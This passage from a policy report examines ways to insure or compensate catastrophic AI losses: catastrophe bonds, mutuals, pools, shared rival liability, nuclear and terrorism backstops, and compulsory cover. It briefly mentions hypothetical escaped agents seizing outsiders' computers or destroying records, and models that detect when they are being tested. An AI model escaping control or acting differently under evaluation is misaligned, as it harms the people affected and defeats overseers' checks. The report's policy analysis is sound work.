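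Trout and colleagues favour a mutual partly because its members would have good reason to pay for safety research and watch each other. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which US nuclear operators own. Trout explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

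AI developers might find it much harder to cooperate in this way. Most nuclear operators served different regions, so they had little to lose by sharing safety lessons, while AI developers compete for the same customers. Close cooperation could also break competition law, and Senator Josh Hawley has rejected any antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. NEIL is also an imperfect precedent because it mainly insures its members' own plants, while a separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers their liability to the public.

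American Nuclear Insurers is a pool, in which many insurers share one risk. Forty insurers that each took $50 million of a developer's risk could together offer $2 billion. If too few volunteered, regulators could force them to take part through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and do somewhat less to prevent accidents. Insurers that had to join would probably recover some of their losses from other customers, so homeowners might help pay for an AI accident.

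### A catastrophe bond for AI

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the place of an insurer. Reti and Weil propose one for AI developers in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). It would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to hedge funds and other specialist investors.
2. The company keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral.
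3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, called the trigger, some or all of the collateral goes towards the damages. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

The money for victims would be set aside in advance, so payment would not depend on an insurer's finances. That makes the bond expensive. Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year, and would want a coupon that covers this loss plus a premium of four to six times the loss. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 per cent of the collateral, or $30 million to $42 million a year for a $300 million bond.

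They think five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year. The resulting $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They hope the collateral could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. But if the five developers divided the initial amount equally, each would have only $70 million to $100 million of cover. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover from insurers in 2025.

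#### When the trigger misses the loss

The trigger for payment could be a court's award of damages, which would match the developer's loss closely but could take years. It could be total AI losses across the industry, but then one developer's carelessness would cost the other developers' investors money. Or it could be a measurable event, which would allow quick payment, but the amount paid might not match the developer's loss.

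Suppose a $300 million bond pays in full whenever a developer's agent controls outsiders' computers without permission for at least 24 hours:

| Event | Damages the developer owes | Bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent disrupts hospitals for three days | $400 million | $300 million |
| An escaped agent spends two days on a company's servers and does little harm | $5 million | $300 million |
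| An escaped agent destroys a company's records in three hours | $400 million | Nothing |
| A faulty medical model injures hundreds of patients | $400 million | Nothing |

The second event resembles the Hugging Face break-in, which California alleges lasted about two and a half days. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable event would move the collateral into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. This would prevent the unnecessary payment in the second case but would not help in the last two, because the money would never reach escrow.

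#### Safety and share prices

Like ordinary insurance, a catastrophe bond gives a developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil therefore propose tying the coupon to an independent index of each developer's safety. Nobody has built this index yet, and it would have the same problems as an underwriter's tests, including models that can detect when they are being tested.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as holders of AI catastrophe bonds lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that protection also costs money.

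They argue that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors disliked the trigger or feared that developers were hiding something. Trout and colleagues think catastrophe bonds would still need expensive risk assessments, and note that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

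### Making rivals pay

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared residual liability. If one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest.

Suppose developer A causes $110 billion of harm and can pay only $50 billion, leaving $60 billion for developers B, C and D to cover. Regulators judge that B, C and D account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the other developers' total riskiness, so B owes $30 billion, C $18 billion and D $12 billion. Friedman suggests that regulators could estimate riskiness from facts such as a company's computing power and AI revenue.

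Victims would receive much more, and B, C and D would have a strong reason to watch A before an accident. They might form a mutual or share safety tools. But A's shareholders would still lose no more than the company was worth, so A would be more careful only if its rivals could see what it was doing and intervene. Under a formula based on computing power and revenue, a large, careful developer would also pay more than a small, reckless one.

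An accident serious enough to bankrupt A might also drive away its rivals' customers and investors, just as those rivals had to find $60 billion. In the worst case, the rule could bankrupt three rivals as well.

### The nuclear scheme

The US has combined private insurance, shared liability and government help since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so Congress created a scheme that now has three layers:

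| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through a policy for each site | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Above the cap | The government, if Congress agrees | No fixed amount |

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, but the law raises it with inflation, and a higher figure has applied since 2023. The law caps the operators' liability at the sum of the first two layers, currently about $16 billion including a surcharge for legal costs. For losses above the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set aside any money.

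Operators pay nothing into the second layer until claims from an accident use up the first. Each then owes at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so full payment would take more than six years. This makes the scheme cheap to run in normal times, but victims of a very large accident might have to wait for compensation.

Trout and colleagues say the scheme has earned the government modest revenue. But the fees for the government's guarantee did little to encourage safety, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

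### The terrorism programme

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted large building projects. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' largest terrorism losses.

The programme pays only if the secretary of the treasury certifies that an attack was terrorism and total insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays claims up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 per cent of anything above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The programme does not cover annual losses above $100 billion.

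The government charges nothing in advance but can later recover some of its costs through a surcharge on commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy. In 2019, Congress renewed it until 31 December 2027.

The programme can cover cyberattacks, but only if they count as terrorism. It might cover the damage if a terrorist used a model to attack a power grid, but it would not cover the same damage by an agent that escaped from a test, because nobody would have been trying to frighten the public or influence the government.

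### How well the comparisons fit AI

Nuclear power and terrorism resemble advanced AI in that disasters are rare and potentially enormous, insurers have few past losses to learn from, and a government could hardly ignore the victims.

The nuclear scheme depends heavily on having many operators. The US has about 95 reactors, so a $15 billion layer costs each about $158 million. If five AI developers had to provide the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that from cash, but the same bill might bankrupt a company such as Mistral.

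Responsibility is also much easier to assign for a nuclear accident than for an AI disaster. A reactor has one operator and one location, and the law directs almost all claims to the operator. An AI disaster could involve a developer, a deployer and a criminal. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes making developers alone liable for catastrophic AI events, up to a cap, whether or not they were careless. He thinks raising the cap beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care. The rule would be simple for insurers, but it would give deployers less reason to keep a model's safeguards on.

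Reactors also change little over decades, whereas an insurance scheme for AI based on this year's models could be badly out of date before its first claim.

### CSIS's staged backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI, meaning government money for losses above what private companies can carry. It prefers the nuclear model because insurers and developers would pay first. As an illustration, it mentions about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If that fund held $20 billion, a $50 billion disaster would cost the government $29.5 billion.

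Under the CSIS proposal, the government would build a database of AI incidents and find out which losses businesses cannot insure, and only then authorise the money. Congress would also define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who decides, to avoid another long dispute like the one over Merck's cyberattack claim.

The database would probably help insurers price common failures, but it would contain few catastrophes, if any. Congress would still have to set the size of the backstop largely by judgment.

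The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, the federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the promise of federal money could make developers and insurers less careful even if the government never had to pay.

### Pricing government cover by asking experts

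In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government directly for cover against disasters too large for insurers. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and experts would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. If a run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

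The experts would need a reason to answer honestly, because nobody can check the true chance of a disaster that has never happened. Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the experts predicted earn more.

Suppose experts have to say whether the annual chance of a disaster is above 1 per cent. They all predict that 20 per cent will say yes, but 30 per cent do. An expert who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while one who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Experts also earn more for predicting the others' answers accurately. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do. An expert can therefore expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, as long as most of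 the others are honest too.

The survey would include developers because they know a lot about their own models. To stop a developer from lowering its own fee, the government could ignore its answers when calculating that fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

The fees would support safety research through a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would top up the contributions to each project until the total equalled the square of the sum of their square roots. A project would receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if a single developer gave $4 million.

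The survey would be much cheaper than inspecting every laboratory and would not require developers to reveal their secrets. But the experts could all be wrong, even if they answered honestly. A fee for each training run would also not reflect risks that depend on what happens after training, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training.

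### The case for compulsory cover

Most of these arrangements need developers to take part, and some would probably refuse. The argument for making them insure has three steps:

- Developers buy less cover than would be good for society.
- Somebody can supply the cover at a tolerable price.
- The cover reduces harm, or at least pays victims who would otherwise receive nothing.

Developers may buy too little cover because of limited assets, overconfidence and competition. But limited assets are a weak argument for requiring the largest companies to carry $2 billion of cover. Anthropic could pay a $2 billion claim with less than 1 per cent of its cash and investments, so its victims would gain very little from the policy itself.

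Requiring Anthropic to carry $2 billion of cover therefore makes sense mainly if the insurer would make the company safer. The evidence that insurers do this is mixed. Texas's drilling law reduced environmental harm, but cyber insurers often failed to reward good security.

If lawmakers only wanted to pay victims, they could let developers use captive insurers with protected funds. They could also tax developers to finance a compensation fund, as the US taxes oil companies to cover spills. Trout thinks such a fund does nothing to make companies more careful, so he would consider it only alongside strict regulation.

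The supply of cover would probably depend on the government, as it did for nuclear plants and for terrorism after 2001.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two ways to write the law, one of which he thinks would achieve very little:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few of the most advanced developers |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
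| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide cover | Almost anyone, including captives | Insurers with strong financial ratings, but no captives that insure only their owner |
| Likely source of cover | Existing specialist insurers | A new mutual or pool |

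Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, charge too little and wait to learn the real risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the richest technology groups would use their own captive insurers. Businesses would at least know more clearly which AI losses their policies covered.

Under the narrow mandate, he expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide $2 billion of cover. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a compulsory pool if they did not. The mutual or the pool would have only a few customers and a great deal to lose, so it would have good reason to study each developer closely.

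Trout works for AIUC, which would probably get more business from the broad mandate, so his preference for the narrow one is more credible than a call for everyone to buy insurance would be.

A $2 billion limit would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the 6 to 10 per cent rates insurers have mentioned to Trout. The real price could be higher, because those rates were for limits of a few hundred million dollars. A $2 billion limit would also pay only a fifth of a $10 billion claim.

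### Objections to a mandate

#### Nobody may sell the cover

If compulsory cover took effect before a mutual or pool existed, developers might have to stop work, or insurers could charge almost anything. Trout agrees that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be bad. The government could avoid this by setting up the pool first and starting with a lower limit.

A mutual would also pay claims with its members' own money. If five members each had a $2 billion limit, they would need $10 billion to be sure of paying everyone in full. A fund of $4 billion would be cheaper, but it could run short if one flaw led to disasters at three of them.

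#### The insurer may monitor badly

A single insurer for the whole industry could have reason to discourage better safety. In a negligence case, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal industry practice. If the insurer paid for research that raised the normal standard, its less careful customers could lose more lawsuits. Trout would therefore combine the mandate with strict liability, under which the insurer pays for any covered harm and saves money only if there is less harm.

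Strict liability would not solve the technical problem of judging whether a new model is safe.

#### Small developers may suffer

A $2 billion policy would be a small expense for Anthropic, but for a developer worth $6 billion, an annual premium of $120 million to $200 million would be 2 to 3 per cent of its value.

Trout would exempt most small developers, or let the required limit grow with a company's activity. Exempting small developers protects competition, but they are the least able to pay victims, so the judgment-proof argument for compulsory cover is strongest for them. Requiring less cover from small companies is a reasonable compromise only if they are likely to cause less harm.

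Trout's ban on captives is partly meant to help smaller developers. If the richest companies insured themselves, the others would have to fund a mutual by themselves.

#### Insurance may replace regulation

Politicians might decide that insurers had the problem under control, and stop building a capable regulator or writing the direct rules that Schwarcz and Wolff prefer.

Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other. For example, insurers lobbied the US government to require airbags, and nuclear operators policed themselves partly because they feared stricter regulation. These examples suggest that insurance works best when regulators are already strong, which is a reason to develop both insurance and regulation. An insurance mandate that replaced direct regulation would be much harder to defend.

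### Weil's punitive damages

Compulsory insurance cannot make a developer pay for a disaster that ends civilisation, or one so large that no fund could cover it. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the bond proposal, has suggested making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. Under his proposal, as Trout's paper on uninsurable risks describes it, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents linked to the uninsurable risk.

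Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller, related accident with $100 million in damages. To make the developer's expected liability cover the larger risk, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

Punitive damages would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that they could never pay for. They would also work without a special insurer or a survey of experts. But a $100 billion award could bankrupt many developers, so their limited assets would weaken the incentive again. Insurance might not help, because some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to pay punitive damages.

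The award in this example would be 1,000 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Trout doubts that Weil's plan would survive a constitutional challenge. He also thinks juries would estimate the link between small accidents and disasters very inconsistently, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety.

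Trout's government fee would be more predictable than Weil's damages, because a developer would know the price before it trained a model. The damages would depend more on what went wrong. Both rely on an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

American lawmakers have mostly written rules about audits, incident reports and lawsuits. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has protected whistleblowers, according to Tam, in *United States*. The main measures that could affect demand for catastrophe cover are:

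| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed on 6 July 2026 | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Pending in May 2026 | Shields developers from liability for mass harm unless they acted intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety plans |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress, June 2026 | Makes large developers hire licensed auditors |
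| CLAIM Act | Draft in Congress, October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in the Senate, autumn 2026 | Makes developers liable for hacking by their agents if they lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared with Congress by November 2026 | Requires tests and outside reviews, and lets a court halt a dangerous model |

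Going by their published summaries, none of these would require developers to buy insurance, and none would create a government backstop. The audit duties described in National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* could still give insurers useful information.

Some of the proposals would change demand for insurance without mentioning it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, which would give developers more reason to insure by making it easier for outsiders to sue them. SB 3444 would reduce demand, since a developer has little reason to insure against damages it would not owe. OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

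Anthropic's proposal focuses on preventing disasters. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that might cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to hold developers responsible under existing law. That would leave courts to decide how to divide damages between developers and deployers, and would not ensure that either could pay them. The competing bills in Congress are unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

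China has gone further towards public support. CSIS reports that in March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions. But the guidelines aim to speed up the use of new technology, and CSIS's example of a Chinese AI insurance policy covers claims such as copyright infringement, which makes it very different from a catastrophe fund.

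A liability law could accidentally make insurance harder to buy. One example is the Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no cap on damages. Each developer that contributed to an AI model could owe the full amount. The bill does not require insurance and provides no backstop.

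It would also cancel any contract term that requires a party that is not a leading AI developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" one that is for this liability. The drafters, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, were probably thinking of contracts that pass the cost to customers. But a liability insurer also promises to defend its policyholder and pay its damages. Unless a state added an exception for insurance, a developer could owe unlimited damages and have an unenforceable policy.
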